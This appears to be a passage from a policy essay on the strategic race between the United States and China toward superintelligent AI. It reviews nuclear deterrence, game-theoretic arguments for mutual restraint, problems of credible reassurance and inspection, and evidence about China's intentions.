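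A lead in AI may not be decisive, especially if the trailing state has nuclear weapons. To be safe from retaliation, the leading state would have to find or intercept almost all of its rival's missiles. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt even if a superintelligent AI directed it. If he is right, a country could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion.

However, a government that feared its missiles could be destroyed might make them quicker to launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A trailing state could in this way increase the risk of nuclear war without attacking anyone or trying to win the AI race.

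A trailing state may also catch up, in which case waiting is better than gambling. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The main counterargument is that a small lead could grow if AI did more and more of the research. The trailing state's forecast therefore matters more than its present position, as it did for Germany and Japan.

Finally, a failed AI gamble could harm everyone, including the state that took it. The same was true of nuclear war, and fear of it made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful. Tan objects that waiting protected each side in the Cold War but would not protect a state whose rival went ahead with dangerous AI. Katzke and Futerman show how this reasoning can mislead a government. Suppose a state thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligent AI, and a 20 percent chance of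 its rival building one if it does not. If the state considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction, it will choose to build the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues likewise think officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent to avoid losing. For the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### Accepting limits

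Katzke and Futerman argue that both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, because a race could lead to war, loss of control over AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is above one in nine. This threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much in the example. If it were worth only 3, the chance would have to be above one half, and if it were worth less than 2, each state would race whatever the other did.

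That illustration treats the two states as equals, but a trailing state would be giving up its chance to catch up, so it may want a share of the benefits in return. In the Roussel model, if the loser of the race keeps half the value of winning, the trailing state's threshold falls from 3.6 to 1.3. In the equal-safety example of Tan's model, a state prefers to come second if it would get more than 29 percent of the prize.

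The trailing state would also have to believe that it would still get its share later. Patell and Guest explain why it is hard to make this promise credible. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today could be trivial to a country with overwhelming power. A new president could have different intentions, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Patell and Guest suggest looking for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy another country's independence, though some would require technology that does not yet exist.

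Reassurance could help even if it were imperfect. If it lowered the chance that the United States would misuse a decisive advantage from 50 to 20 percent, the 12.5 percent chance in the earlier example would fall to 5 percent. It might also only need to last until the other country caught up or found another source of strength. Patell and Guest mention related work on restraint by several researchers, including Michael Mazarr. In one of these studies, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

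Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI, and it would not yet be part of the economy, so inspectors could check for it without seeing much else. But inspectors who saw enough to verify an agreement might also learn military or technical secrets. The leading state has more technical secrets to lose, so it could be the one that refuses inspections.

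### What China's behavior shows

According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in an all-out race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. However, Roussel and colleagues cite a roadmap to superintelligence from the head of Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, so it does not show what risks the Chinese government would accept.

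China's apparent restraint could mean that its leaders dislike risk, doubt that superintelligence is possible soon, lack the chips to race, or find copying good enough. Chinese companies' copying of American models is equally weak evidence of the government's attitude to risk, because copying is cheap and the companies have commercial reasons to do it.

If disbelief explains China's restraint, that restraint could end quickly once Chinese leaders changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. American companies could have the same effect without any action by their government. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed people at the board game Go. It found that the researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American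 state power.
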